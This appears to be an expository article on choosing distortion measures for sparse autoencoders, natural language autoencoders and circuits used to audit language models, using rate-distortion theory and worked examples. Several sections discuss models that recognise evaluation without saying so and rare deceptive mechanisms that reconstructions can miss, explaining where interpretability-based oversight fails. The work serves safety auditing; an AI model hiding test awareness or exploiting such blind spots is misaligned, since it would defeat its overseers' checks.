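# Choosing a distortion measure for reconstructions of a model's internals

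## Reconstructions, rate and distortion

Interpretability research studies how a neural network arrives at its outputs by examining the numbers it computes along the way. Even GPT-2 Small, a tiny language model by present standards, produces 768 of these numbers at each layer for each token (a word or piece of a word), and a single one seldom has an obvious meaning. Many methods therefore replace the numbers with a simpler description, such as a short list of features or a paragraph of text, and check the description by rebuilding the numbers from it. Researchers then draw conclusions from the description, some of which bear on safety. For example, they may conclude that the model recognises when it is being tested, or that it intends to mislead a user.

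A reconstruction of a model's internals almost never matches the original numbers exactly. A distortion measure is a function that scores how bad the mismatch is. One such measure is squared error. Others measure how far the model's predictions move, or how often it still takes the same action, when the rebuilt numbers replace the originals. These measures can rank the same two reconstructions in opposite orders, so anyone who relies on a conclusion drawn from a reconstruction needs to know which measure, if any, tracks whether that conclusion also holds for the original model. The vocabulary for this problem comes from rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that Claude Shannon founded to study lossy compression.

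### Activations, sparse autoencoders and splicing

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token position. Later layers take the activation as input and add to it, and the last layer turns the result into probabilities for the next token.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that rewrites an activation x as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. It works in two steps:

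z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line, the encoder, computes a score for every entry in the dictionary, then uses the function σ to set most of the scores to zero. In the common TopK design, σ keeps only the k largest scores. The second line, the decoder, multiplies each remaining score by its dictionary vector and adds up the results to give the reconstruction x̂. Each dictionary entry is a feature. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one recognisable concept, so that a person can read the list of active features as an account of what the model represents at that point. Training minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖², with a limit or a penalty on how many features are active.

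In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) used SAEs with typical settings of 64 active features and a dictionary with four times as many entries as the activation has dimensions. They scored the SAEs by the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the average squared error divided by the variance of the activations. FVU is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for always guessing the average activation.

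Splicing tests a reconstruction inside the model. The researcher runs the model up to the chosen layer, replaces the activation with its reconstruction, and runs the remaining layers unchanged, so any change in the output comes from the reconstruction error. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) reports both activation error and spliced output for feature dictionaries that each serve several small language models at once. On two of the four models studied, the two measures rank two older methods, USAE and the crosscoder, differently. On Qwen3, USAE explained 76.0% of the activation variance and the crosscoder only 67.9%, but splicing in the crosscoder's reconstructions disturbed the model's predictions slightly less. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions, was 0.477 for the crosscoder and 0.503 for USAE. Llama-3.2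 showed the same reversal with a wider gap in KL divergence, 0.570 for the crosscoder and 0.712 for USAE. On the other two models, USAE did better on both measures.

*ReSAE* (2026) explains that when reconstructions are spliced in at several layers in one run, each later SAE receives an activation that the earlier replacements have already altered. Its input can drift away from the clean activations it was trained on. Scores from one layer at a time may therefore understate the distortion when several reconstructions run together.

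SAEs are only one way to build a reconstruction. Another is a natural language autoencoder (NLA), in which one language model describes an activation in text and a second rebuilds the activation from that text alone. The two models are trained together to minimise squared error. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built NLAs at Anthropic and used them to audit the company's Claude Opus 4.6 model before its release. The descriptions suggested that the model sometimes believed it was being evaluated but did not mention it. The NLAs explained 60–80% of the activation variance, and it is unclear whether the remaining 20–40% could affect such a finding. A circuit is a reconstruction on a larger scale. It is a small subset of the model's components and connections that, according to the researcher,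 carries out some task without the rest.

### The rate-distortion function

Shannon's setting has a sender and a receiver. The sender observes X and transmits a limited number of bits, from which the receiver produces an approximation X̂. The rate is the number of bits per sample. The distortion measure d(x, x̂) is the cost of ending up with x̂ when the truth was x. The rate-distortion function then gives the lowest rate that can hold the average cost to D:

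R(D) = min I(X; X̂), subject to E[d(X, X̂)] ≤ D

The mutual information I(X; X̂) is the number of bits by which knowing the reconstruction X̂ reduces uncertainty about the original X. The minimum is taken over every rule, including random ones, for producing X̂ from X that keeps the expected distortion within D. The rate is zero if D is large enough to allow a constant X̂, and it rises as D decreases below that point. No code can achieve a lower rate at distortion D, but codes that handle long blocks of samples together can come close to this minimum.

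This definition takes the distortion measure d as given. The theory gives the lowest rate that keeps d within a set limit, but no reason to prefer one d over another. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Lossy Compression for a Vector Gaussian Source under Individual Distortion Criteria*, call the choice "key to establishing" the function. Lecture slides from Linköping University use mean squared error for real-valued signals and the share of wrong symbols for discrete ones, with a different R(D) in each case. SAE researchers must also choose a measure for training. They usually minimise squared error, but *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) notes that some SAEs are instead trained to minimise the KL divergence between the model's original output and its output when the reconstruction is spliced in.

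For a single Gaussian variable with variance σ², the rate-distortion function under squared error is R(D) = ½ log₂(σ²/D) when D is below σ², and zero otherwise. Solving for D gives D = σ² · 2^(−2R), so each extra bit cuts the squared error to a quarter of its previous value.

### Three components and three bits

For example, an activation might have three independent Gaussian components, with variances 16, 4 and 0.25. The third carries a safety-relevant signal. It is positive when the model classifies its input as a test and negative otherwise. The rate is limited to 3 bits per activation.

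Under plain squared error, each bit removes three quarters of the remaining error in the component that receives it, so the next bit should always go where the remaining error is largest. The first bit goes to the first component and reduces its error from 16 to 4, which equals the second component's error. The remaining two bits go one to each of these components and reduce both errors to 1. The third component gets no bits, so its error is its entire variance, 0.25.

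The general rule, called reverse water-filling, sets a level λ and gives each component whose variance exceeds λ enough bits to bring its error down to λ. The other components get no bits. Here λ is 1 and the third component's variance is below it, so the receiver writes zero for that component every time. TU Berlin's *Gaussian Rate-Distortion and Reverse Waterfilling* describes such a component as "drowned" in distortion. The total error is still only 2.25 out of a total variance of 20.25, an FVU of 0.11, and someone reading a report of "89% of variance explained" could not tell that the one component of interest was missing.

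Even with a larger budget, the third component receives no bits until the errors of the other two have fallen to 0.25, which takes 5 bits. At that point the FVU is down to 0.037, but the signal is still missing completely.

Weighting squared error in the third component by 16 is the same as stretching that component by a factor of 4, which raises its variance from 0.25 to 4. The ordinary rule then applies to variances of 16, 4 and 4. All three now lie above the water level λ, so ½ log₂(16 · 4 · 4 / λ³) = 3, which gives λ³ = 4 and λ ≈ 1.587. Dividing the third error by 16 returns it to the original scale.

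| Component | Variance | Bits, plain squared error | Error left | Bits, third error × 16 | Error left (original scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 16 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 | 1.587 |
| Second | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 1.587 |
| Third | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.099 |
| FVU | | | 0.11 | | 0.16 |

The same 3 bits now preserve about 60% of the third component's variance, and the FVU rises from 0.11 to 0.16. The second reconstruction has a higher total plain squared error than the first (3.27 against 2.25) but a lower weighted error (4.76 against 6). Each reconstruction is the best possible for its own measure. The sender would need 7 bits to preserve as much of the third component while minimising plain squared error.

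The optimal code keeps 60% of the variance of the third component, whose sign indicates whether the model thinks it faces a test. The reconstructed sign matches the original about 78% of the time, compared with 50% under the first allocation. An analyst who needs only the sign could define the distortion as the share of wrong signs and ignore the rest of the activation. Positive and negative signs are equally likely, so the formula for a binary source gives a rate of 1 bit if the sign must always be right and 0.53 bits if it must be right 90% of the time. That code would be useless as a general description of the activation.

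An alternative to weighting is to cap each component's error separately instead of capping the sum. Chen and colleagues take this approach, which suits data in which some parts are critical and others expendable. For the three components here, capping the errors at 1.587, 1.587 and 0.099 requires exactly 3 bits and gives the same allocation as weighting. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) describes toy neural networks that must represent many features with few neurons, and whose training loss multiplies each feature's squared error by an importance weight.

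The experimenter sets the importances by hand in those toy networks, but nobody has such a list for real activations. Setting the weight of 16 requires knowing where the test signal sits, so a concept that nobody has located can't be weighted. Real components are also correlated. For correlated Gaussians, water-filling applies to the principal components, the uncorrelated directions along which the data vary most, and a safety-relevant signal may be spread over several of them. Real activations aren't Gaussian either, but the Gaussian formula still gives an upper limit on the bits required for any source of a given variance.

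In real models, the imbalance can be far more extreme than 16 to 0.25. Delisle and Tan found models in which a single direction holds up to 99.9% of the activation variance, because a few numbers in the activation are enormous. Their SAEs for the model Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33.0% of the variance outside that direction. As in the example, the variance outside the dominant direction is such a small share of the total, roughly a thousandth, that missing a third of it barely changes the total explained. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back to the finished reconstruction, the error in the remainder fell by 33.9% with the same number of active features. Part of the error therefore arose because the dominant direction had tied up features, but about two-thirds of the error remained.

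### What counts as rate for an SAE

Applying rate-distortion theory to an SAE requires choosing a quantity to stand in for bits. In *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) imagine a sender and a receiver who both have a copy of the trained SAE. The sender computes the feature scores for an activation and transmits only those, and the receiver runs the decoder on them. The rate is the average number of active features, and the distortion is squared error. The dictionary doesn't add to the rate because both sides already have it. This fits the common practice of comparing SAEs by their error at a given number of active features, but an SAE can score well on both measures even if its features each mix several concepts.

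The number of active features is a stand-in for bits, and a rough one. To transmit one active feature the sender must state which feature it is and how strong. Naming one entry out of 4,096 takes 12 bits, as *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents* (2026) points out in adding up its own message sizes, and naming one out of a million takes about 20. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, turn this into an approximate upper bound on the description length of an activation, meaning the number of bits needed to send it:

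description length ≤ k(B + log₂ M)

Here k is the number of active features, M is the size of the dictionary and B is the number of bits for each feature's strength. One public SAE for GPT-2 has 65 active features out of 25,000. At 7 bits per strength, the bound is 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 raw numbers at the same precision would take 5,376 bits. This comparison somewhat overstates the SAE's advantage, since its reconstruction captures only 93% of the variance.

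Counting active features alone amounts to dropping the log₂ M term, and then a wider dictionary is free. With more entries to choose from, an SAE can usually reach the same error with fewer of them active, so the count keeps rewarding width until it arrives at an absurd limit: one dictionary entry for every possible activation, exactly one active feature per token, and zero error. That is a lookup table, and it explains nothing. In bits it stops looking cheap. For GPT-2, with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and sequences of 128 tokens, naming the right entry takes about 1,999 bits, and the strength adds 7. (The paper prints 13,993 bits for this case, apparently multiplying the two terms where its own formula adds them. The lookup table loses to the 1,405-bit SAE either way.)

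The same bias appears well short of the limit. Suppose two concepts, A and B, are each present 10% of the time, independently. An SAE with one feature for each has 0.2 active features on average. An SAE with three features, for "A only", "B only" and "both", has 0.19 and reconstructs equally well, so counting active features always favours the three-feature version. Ayonrinde and colleagues instead compare entropies, the average numbers of bits needed to transmit the features' on-off states one feature at a time. The two-feature version needs 0.938 bits and the three-feature version 0.954, so the extra feature increases the number of bits. If A and B appeared together 8% of the time, the three-feature version would need only 0.685 bits, and a dedicated feature for the pair would be worth adding.

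They also tried the idea on images of handwritten digits, training SAEs of many widths to the same reconstruction error and comparing their description lengths. The narrow SAEs, which had many active features, learned small fragments and dots. The very wide ones, which had few active features, learned something close to whole digits from the training set. SAEs of intermediate width gave the shortest descriptions, with features that look like pen strokes and recur across different digits. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a small problem where a person can judge the features by eye, which is much harder for a language model.

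The full description has two parts: the feature scores, which the sender transmits for every activation, and the decoder (the dictionary), which the sender transmits once. Ayonrinde and colleagues ignore the decoder because its share of the bits per activation approaches zero as the dataset grows. This assumes that the decoder does not grow with the data. A lookup table for a sample of 5 million activations needs only about 23 bits to identify an entry, a small fraction of 1,405. But storing one entry per activation takes as many bits as sending the raw numbers, and the table fails on activations outside the sample. An analyst who uses description length to choose among very wide SAEs should therefore count the decoder, or at least measure the error on fresh data.

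Using description length fixes the measure of rate but leaves the choice of distortion measure open. Ayonrinde and colleagues select the SAE with the shortest description among those whose loss stays within a tolerance. That loss can be either the squared error or the change in the model's prediction loss after the reconstruction is spliced in, and the two can lead to very different bit counts. *Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference* (2026) evaluated compression in GPT-2 Small by perplexity, an output-based measure of how well the model predicts the next token. With a learned compressor at an early layer, 150 bits per token were enough to match the perplexity of the uncompressed version, which used 12,288. The SAE's 1,405 bits come from a later layer and a different distortion measure, so the two figures are only loosely comparable. Part of the gap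 also arises because a compressor can combine information in any way that saves bits, while an SAE's features are useful to a reader only if each one makes sense on its own.

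## Stating the safety conclusion before choosing a measure

A transcript of recorded speech takes far fewer bits than the waveform and loses nothing if only the words matter, but it is useless for identifying the speaker. In *The information bottleneck method*, Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) use speech to argue that a distortion measure determines which features of a signal count as relevant, so an arbitrary measure selects features arbitrarily. The same applies to a model's activations, so an analyst should write down the safety conclusion first, then work out what a reconstruction must preserve for that conclusion to hold for the original model.

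### Four kinds of conclusion

"The model represents that it is being tested" is a conclusion about the presence of information. To support it, an analyst must be able to tell tests from ordinary prompts using the activation. The reconstruction must preserve that distinction and can lose everything else. In the three-component example above, keeping the sign of the smallest component would be enough.

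However, "represents" is a stronger claim than this. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) separates evidence of association, evidence from interventions and claims about what would have happened on a particular prompt. If activations at some layer predict refusals, that shows only that refusal can be decoded there. Some other concept, computed in earlier layers, might cause both the activations and the refusals. Likewise, an activation might separate tests from ordinary prompts only because tests tend to look like exams. Even a perfect reconstruction would not show whether that is the reason.

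Because "No deceptive mechanism was found" is a conclusion about absence, it requires the reconstruction to preserve any trace of such mechanisms, including kinds nobody has thought of.

If the conclusion is causal, such as "this feature produces the refusal", the effects of changes to the reconstruction must also hold for the original activation. For example, if switching the feature off in the reconstruction stops the refusal, the matching change to the original activation must stop it too. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives three scores for causal claims. Necessity is the share of the behaviour that disappears when the researcher disables the component. Sufficiency is the share that remains when the researcher sets everything else to reference values. Specificity compares the effect on the target behaviour with the effects on other behaviours.

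A feature can influence refusal without being the only route to it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports several refusal-related directions that differ geometrically, yet pushing activations along any of them increased refusals in much the same way, including refusals of harmless prompts. According to Joshi and colleagues, a successful intervention supports the claim that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions. It doesn't show that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism.

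The conclusion that a model will refuse requests for help with building a weapon is a prediction. The reconstruction only has to make the same decision as the model on each request, and it may reach that decision in a different way. But the prediction also covers requests that nobody has written yet.

### When a conclusion survives

Let v be a fixed procedure that returns a verdict, such as "refuses" or "test recognised", when an analyst applies it to an input s and to either the original model M or its reconstruction M̂. The conclusion survives on a set of inputs S if

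v(M, s) = v(M̂, s) for every s in S

For a claim of absence, a single verdict covers the whole set ("nothing found on any input in S"), and it must be the same for M and M̂.

A safety conclusion survives if the detector gives the same verdict on the original and the reconstruction, even if both verdicts are wrong. For example, exam formatting can mislead a detector in the same way on both. Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee survival. A yes-or-no detector that is right on 90% of prompts with the original activations and on 90% with the reconstructions could still give different verdicts on up to 20% of prompts.

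The definition means little until someone states S. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that a circuit can match the model on one input while computing a vastly different function everywhere else. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) require the circuit's output to stay within a tolerance δ of the model's output for every input in a continuous region around the chosen examples, and prove this with verification software.

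On four image datasets, only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits checked on samples met this requirement. The circuits found with the verifier all met it and were only slightly larger. On CIFAR-10, they had 19.2 components on average, against 16.5. But finding one took about 50 minutes instead of a quarter of a second. The networks were also small vision networks, and verifiers can't yet do this for leading language models. A bound on outputs also guarantees a verdict only when the margin is large enough. If every output score moves by at most δ, the top answer is certain to stay on top only if it led by more than 2δ.

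The ideal distortion measure for a given conclusion is the share of inputs on which the verdicts differ. Analysts often can't compute it because they can't read the raw activation, and so can't apply v to the original. The other measures are substitutes, and whether a substitute tracks the conclusion's survival is an empirical question.

### Why absence is the hardest case

An SAE or NLA computes its reconstruction X̂ from the activation X alone. The reconstruction therefore can't contain more information than the activation about any variable Y, such as whether the prompt is a test:

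I(X̂; Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

Reconstructions can show that information is present in the original activations, but not that it is absent. If an analyst can reliably tell tests from ordinary prompts using the reconstructions, the original activations must also contain that information. A single text description can still be wrong about a single prompt, and the guarantee fails for a replacement model that reads the prompt itself. If the reconstructions contain no information about whether a prompt is a test, the originals may still contain plenty, because the reconstruction may have dropped it.

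SAEs tend to drop the less common features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time, and trained four types of SAE with the correct dictionary size and number of active features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

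Squared error does little to push an SAE to learn rare features. The feature frequencies in this experiment ranged from about 1 in 16 samples to 1 in 316,000, so the most common features contributed nearly 20,000 times as much variance as the rarest. A deceptive mechanism that is active only when the model sees a real opportunity would presumably be among the rare ones. An SAE can also get a respectable reconstruction score while finding almost none of the features. In a simpler version of the experiment, where all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, while a BatchTopK SAE recovered only 3 of the 3,200 but still explained about two-thirds of the variance.

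A feature missing from the dictionary may still be present in the reconstruction as a mixture of other features. A trained detector could then recover it, but a person reading the feature list would not notice it. A conclusion that the model lacks a feature can therefore be wrong because the reconstruction lost the feature's signal or because the signal survives only as a mixture, and these two failures need different measures.

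Chance also affects what a dictionary contains. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that SAEs with 131,000 entries, trained on the same layer of Llama 3 8B from different random starting points, shared only 30% of their features. Delisle and Tan found that, in models with a dominant activation direction, an average of 47 of an SAE's 50 most important features had no match in a second training run. Searching several dictionaries would reduce the risk of missing a feature by chance, but it would help little with rare features, since all the dictionaries would share the same bias towards common ones.

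### Distortion about a hidden variable

In Shannon's original setting, the sender observes the very thing that the receiver wants. An analyst who asks whether a prompt is a test wants a hidden variable Y, and the activation X is only imperfect evidence of it. Information theorists call this indirect, or remote, source coding. (Many of their papers write X for the hidden variable and Y for the observed one.) Kipnis, Rini and Goldsmith (2015), in *Indirect Rate-Distortion Function of a Binary i.i.d Source*, explain how to reduce it to the ordinary problem, a technique that Gastpar and Sula (2024), in *Shannon Bounds for Quadratic Rate-Distortion Problems*, trace to Toby Berger's textbook. Take the distortion d(y, ŷ) between the hidden variable and the receiver's guess, and average it over the values of Y that are possible given the activation:

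d*(x, ŷ) = E[d(Y, ŷ) | X = x]

This new measure depends only on the activation and the guess, so the standard theory applies to it. If d counts wrong guesses, d* is the probability that the guess is wrong given this activation. If d is squared error, the total splits in two:

E[(Y − Ŷ)²] = E[(Y − E[Y|X])²] + E[(E[Y|X] − Ŷ)²]

The first term is the error of the best estimate of Y from the complete activation. Only the second term depends on the code, so the sender should compute the best estimate of Y, compress it, and ignore the rest of the activation.

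Suppose that half of all prompts are tests, that the sender sees only the sign of the third component in the earlier example, and that this sign correctly indicates whether a prompt is a test 90% of the time. A receiver who gets every sign exactly, at 1 bit each, is still wrong 10% of the time. If the receiver may be wrong 20% of the time, the formula in Kipnis and colleagues gives a rate of 0.46 bits, compared with 0.28 bits if the sign were always correct. An analyst who finds a 12% error rate on reconstructions should compare it with the 10% rate on the original activations rather than with zero, because the reconstruction didn't cause the errors that were already there.

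Indirect coding still requires someone to choose d(y, ŷ). The information bottleneck of Tishby and colleagues removes that choice as well. It looks for the shortest description of X that keeps a given amount of information about Y, by minimising

I(X; X̂) − β I(X̂; Y)

where β sets the value of a bit about Y relative to a bit of description. In ordinary rate-distortion theory, the optimal rule picks a reconstruction with probability proportional to p(x̂) exp(−β d(x, x̂)), so costly reconstructions become exponentially less likely. The bottleneck's solution has the same form, with a KL divergence where d would be:

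d(x, x̂) = KL[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|x̂)]

This measure follows from the minimisation and is not assumed at the start. It compares what the activation implies about Y with what the reconstruction implies. If the activation implies a 90% probability of a test and the reconstruction implies only 60%, the distortion is 0.33 bits. Two very different activations can share a reconstruction with zero distortion if they imply the same probability. Averaged over inputs, the distortion equals I(X; Y) − I(X̂; Y), the information about Y that the reconstruction has lost.

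When Y is the model's next token, this resembles downstream KL, the divergence between the model's predictions before and after the reconstruction is spliced in. But p(y|x̂) is the best prediction anyone could make from the reconstruction, whereas splicing relies on the model's own later layers, which may handle the reconstruction badly. A refitted readout, which is a predictor trained afresh on reconstructions, is meant to approximate p(y|x̂).

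The information bottleneck replaces the choice of a distortion measure d with the choice of a relevance variable Y. This helps when the safety conclusion is that something is present in the model, because the conclusion names Y and researchers can collect labelled tests. However, the labels record whether a prompt *is* a test, while the conclusion is about whether the model takes it to be one. When the conclusion is that a mechanism is absent, there may be no labels at all, because nobody has examples of an undiscovered mechanism.

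### Which inputs, and the worst of them

Rate-distortion theory usually limits the average distortion, which can hide rare failures. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso tested three published circuits. For a million pairs of prompts per circuit, they ran the model on one prompt and replaced the contributions from outside the circuit with those from the other. One circuit, in GPT-2 Small, completes sentences such as "Afterwards, Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a necklace to" with the name "Mary". The KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's averaged 5.15 but reached 14.64. The worst cases often involved a kiss or a necklace, which suggests that components outside the circuit matter in romantic contexts. The test was harsher than the original evaluations because the replacement prompts could differ from the main prompt in more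 ways.

Another circuit continues a phrase like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17" with a later year. Its KL divergence from the model averaged 2.09 and peaked at 5.31, but even in the ten worst cases its top answer matched the model's. A prediction about the top answer would have held in those cases, though an analyst who looked only at the KL divergence would have rejected it.

About 1,050 random inputs are enough to put an upper bound on the 99th percentile with 95% confidence, but the maximum is harder to bound. If a circuit fails on one input in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 will miss the failure about 90% of the time, and someone trying to break the model won't choose inputs at random. An average may be fine for estimating how often a model refuses weapons requests, but it is a poor basis for claiming that the model always refuses them, when a single lapse could do serious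 harm.

The source of the inputs matters as much as the statistic. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* compares two SAEs for a small chat model, one trained on web text and the other on chat conversations. On chat data, the web-text SAE explained 75% of the variance and the chat SAE 81%, a modest gap. The paper also tests how well each SAE reconstructs the "refusal direction", the average difference between activations on harmful and harmless instructions. It took more than 32 features from the web-text SAE to reconstruct this direction better than a single feature from the chat SAE. This is probably because web text contains few harmful instructions, so a feature for them would rarely be useful. Variance explained, even when measured on chat data, did not show how badly the web-text SAE handled the refusal direction.

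A test set can also be too narrow. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* reports that features for whether a question is answerable transfer inconsistently to other domains. S should therefore consist of the inputs the conclusion is about, including every kind it covers.

### The dispute over faithfulness

Interpretability researchers often say that an explanation should be "faithful" to the model. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that this requirement can't settle the choice of measure. They study explanations that score or select parts of the input, and show that established criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

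For example, suppose that a model refuses a request with probability 0.9. The request names two dangerous chemicals and includes the phrase "step by step". Without the phrase, naming either chemical or both gives a refusal probability of 0.5. The phrase alone gives only 0.1, but adding it to at least one chemical raises the probability to 0.9. One explanation selects the first chemical and another selects the phrase. Under the sufficiency criterion, we keep only the selected words and prefer the explanation that preserves more of the refusal probability. We therefore prefer the first explanation, since the chemical alone gives 0.5 and the phrase alone gives 0.1. Under the comprehensiveness criterion, we delete the selected words and prefer the explanation that causes the larger drop. We then prefer the second explanation, because deleting the phrase lowers the probability to 0.5, while deleting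 the first chemical changes nothing as long as the other is still there.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is "incompletely specified". People can agree that an explanation should describe the model accurately and still disagree about what the explanation claims, which comparisons test the claim, and how to combine the results. Better measurement won't resolve this because the criteria measure different things, so the choice among them has to depend on the intended use. Their main case is the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. If two problems raise an applicant's risk score by 4 points only in combination, a common method assigns 2 points to each, and a short list of reasons can then omit both in favor of independent problems worth 3 and 2.5 points. Yet fixing either one would help the applicant most, because it would remove all 4 points. The same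 difficulty arises with a claim that one feature "produces" a refusal whenever two features have to act together.

Their argument covers explanations that can be checked against the model's outputs. They acknowledge a deeper disagreement over whether an accurate explanation must also match the internal computation. Matching that computation is often the whole purpose of using SAEs and circuits. Hadad and colleagues give a toy network with two yes-or-no inputs, x₁ and x₂, whose output always equals x₂. One circuit inside it copies x₂. Another combines x₁ with a component that already mixes x₁ and x₂, so that x₁ cancels out. Both circuits match the network on every possible input, but as explanations they differ on whether x₁ takes part in the computation. Perfect agreement in behaviour is therefore enough to predict the network's outputs on those inputs, but not to establish what causes them.

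Barez and colleagues call the general version of this the proxy fidelity problem. SAEs and replacement models are proxies for the target model, and a proxy can contain mechanisms that the target lacks, or lack mechanisms that the target has. Finding no "deception circuits" in a proxy is therefore a weak guarantee that the target has none. One remedy is to swap the values of matching internal variables between inputs, in both the proxy and the target, and check that the outputs change in the same way. Because this tests mechanisms that researchers have already identified, it is more useful for showing that a mechanism causes a behavior than for showing that a mechanism is absent. A theoretical limit on how far the proxy's computation can differ from the target's at a given reconstruction error would help with both, but Barez and colleagues list it as future work.

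The table lists measures worth trying for each kind of conclusion. "Explanation utility", from the same survey, is how much more accurately people predict the model's behaviour when they have the explanation.

| Conclusion | What must be preserved | Inputs to test | Candidate measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence: "the model represents that it is being tested" | The difference between tests and ordinary prompts | Tests and ordinary prompts in varied formats | Accuracy of a refitted readout compared with the original activations; information lost about Y |
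| Absence: "no deceptive mechanism was found" | Any trace of such a mechanism, however rare | Situations where deception would pay, including rare ones | Worst-case error; error outside the dominant directions; recovery of known rare features |
| Cause: "this feature produces the refusal" | The effects of changing the feature | Requests the model refuses, plus harmless ones | Match between the effects of interventions on original and reconstruction; necessity, sufficiency and specificity |
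| Prediction: "it will refuse such requests" | The decision on each request | New requests of the same kind, including adversarial ones | Behavioural agreement; average and high percentiles of downstream KL; explanation utility for text |

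## Measuring activation error

The simplest distortion measures compare an activation with its reconstruction without running the rest of the model. SAE papers routinely report at least one.

### The formulas

Let x_n be the activation at the n-th of N tokens, x̂_n its reconstruction and μ the average activation. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared distance between activation and reconstruction:

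MSE = (1/N) Σ ‖x_n − x̂_n‖²

Its size depends on the scale of the activations, which differs between layers and models. Doubling every activation and every reconstruction quadruples the MSE, though nothing of interest has changed. FVU removes the scale by dividing by the total squared distance from the average:

FVU = Σ ‖x_n − x̂_n‖² / Σ ‖x_n − μ‖²

Explained variance is 1 − FVU. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) points out that FVU can exceed 1, which means the reconstructions are worse than always guessing the average activation.

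*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a slightly different formula, which divides the variance of the error by the variance of the activations. A constant error has no variance, so an SAE whose reconstructions were all off by the same vector would get a perfect score.

Cosine similarity compares directions and ignores lengths:

cosine similarity = (1/N) Σ (x_n · x̂_n) / (‖x_n‖ ‖x̂_n‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It ignores length, so a reconstruction that points the right way but is half as long as it should be still scores 1. This matters because SAE reconstructions tend to be too short. Cosine similarity also doesn't subtract the average activation, so if all activations share a large common component, always guessing the average scores high even though its fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is 1.

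### Two definitions of explained variance

The FVU formula above sums the errors and the distances over all tokens, then divides the total error by the total distance. Some software instead computes a ratio for each token and averages the ratios, which can give a very different result. In the example below, μ comes from a large dataset, and the test set has two tokens.

| Token | Squared distance from μ | Squared error | Ratio |
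|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 10 | 0.10 |
| Second | 4 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Both | 104 | 12 | 0.12 from the totals, 0.30 as an average of ratios |

The same reconstructions explain 88% of the variance by the first method and 70% by the second. The second method gives both tokens equal weight, although one of them contributes almost all the variance. It also gives misleading results for tokens close to the average. If the second token's squared distance from the average were 0.1 instead of 4, its ratio would be 20 and the second method would give an explained variance of about −900%, while the first would still give 88%.

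Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, encountered this problem when he compared SAEs with K-means clustering, which sorts activations into groups and replaces each one with its group's average. His first comparison suggested that clustering did as well as SAEs with over 100 active features. However, he had calculated the clustering figures as a ratio of totals, while the SAE figures came from the benchmark SAEBench, which at the time averaged the ratios for individual tokens. With the same definition for both, clustering explained 72–87% of the variance, about as much as basic SAEs and less than the better ones.

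He also found that, within any one layer, the two definitions gave roughly proportional results for the SAEs he checked, so either would usually rank them the same way. The proportion differed between layers, though, and a comparison that mixes definitions is meaningless. Researchers should report the version that divides totals, because only that version is a fraction of the variance. If they care about tokens with small activations, they can also report the median error per token separately.

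### What speaks for activation error

Activation error is quick to compute. With stored activations, FVU takes one pass through the SAE and no further use of the language model. By comparison, the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the eight metrics in SAEBench take about 110 minutes per SAE on one graphics card, after 152 minutes of setup. The survey also describes an audit of SAE metrics by Chanin (2026), in which reconstruction metrics were the best at detecting differences between SAEs that exceeded the noise.

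Activation error also requires no choice of task, and it covers information that the model isn't currently using. Suppose a model has recognised halfway through a prompt that it is being tested, but this doesn't affect the next few words. If a reconstruction lost that information, a measure based on those words would miss the loss. Activation error would include the loss because it covers every direction in which the activation varies.

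A low fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) guarantees less about directions that hold a smaller share of the variance. The error along one direction can't exceed the total error, so if a direction holds a share s of the variance, and s is larger than the FVU, the reconstruction must explain at least 1 − FVU/s of the variance along it. At an FVU of 0.2, the reconstruction explains at least 60% of the variance along a direction that holds half of the total. A direction with less than a fifth of the variance has no guarantee at this FVU and may be missing completely. Most concepts an analyst might look for probably fall in this group.

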